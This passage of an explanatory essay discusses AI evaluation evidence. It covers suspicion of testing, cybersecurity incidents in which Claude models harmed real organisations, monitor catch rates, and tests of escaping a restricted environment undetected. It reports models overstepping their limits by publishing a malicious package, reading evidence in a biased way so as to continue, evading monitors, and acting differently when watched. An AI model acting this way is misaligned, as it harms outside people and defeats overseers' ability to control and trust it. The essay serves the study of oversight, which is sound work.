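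Still, a figure this high leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If 96% of 300 clean trials involved suspicion, only 12 didn't. Twelve clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, while 300 would show that it is below about 1%. Even those 12 may be unreliable, since a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

### Real systems that models took for simulations

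Worse behaviour can also accompany a model's belief that it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had already disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and had at first regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything was simulated.

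Anthropic's later analysis, which was less reassuring, examined a case in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library and 15 real systems had installed it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing.

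This weakens the defence that the model was only playing along with an exercise. If its stated belief had determined its actions, clearer evidence should have made a larger difference. The model was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue.

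Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Without such an exercise, even a much longer record of the usual tests wouldn't have helped. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so five trials under those conditions would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

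Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time in the simulation. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would stop in the same real situation.

The assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents therefore show that a restriction can conceal a problem even when a model isn't deceiving anyone, for example by behaving well to earn more freedom. Anthropic believes that if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, the incidents wouldn't have happened and the models' willingness to take such actions would have done no harm outside the test.

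### What monitoring and reversible steps can still show

People can also collect evidence from real use, where the consequences are real even if the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. Good behaviour in monitored use is still useful evidence if the model behaves well because it expects monitoring, but it becomes much weaker evidence if the next relaxation removes the monitoring.

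Imperfect monitoring weakens the bound predictably. If a monitor catches half of all failures, 300 trials without an alarm show that the failure rate is below about 2%, rather than 1%. If it catches a tenth of them, the bound is about 10%. The operator therefore has to measure the proportion caught by testing the monitor on known failures, and repeat the test when the model changes.

Recent figures show why the second check matters. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's findings, describes tests in which models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions. In the environment with the weakest protection, Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off and refused in 64% of runs,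 so about 16% of all runs ended in undetected success. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Jordan Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks people can usually catch today's models when they deliberately do something bad, but warns that oversight may become much harder. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the cybersecurity incidents, but monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

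Reversible steps reduce the harm when relaxing caution turns out to be a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design before resuming most of its work about two months later. The pause let the institute withdraw the models' access, but it couldn't undo what they had already done to people outside the test.
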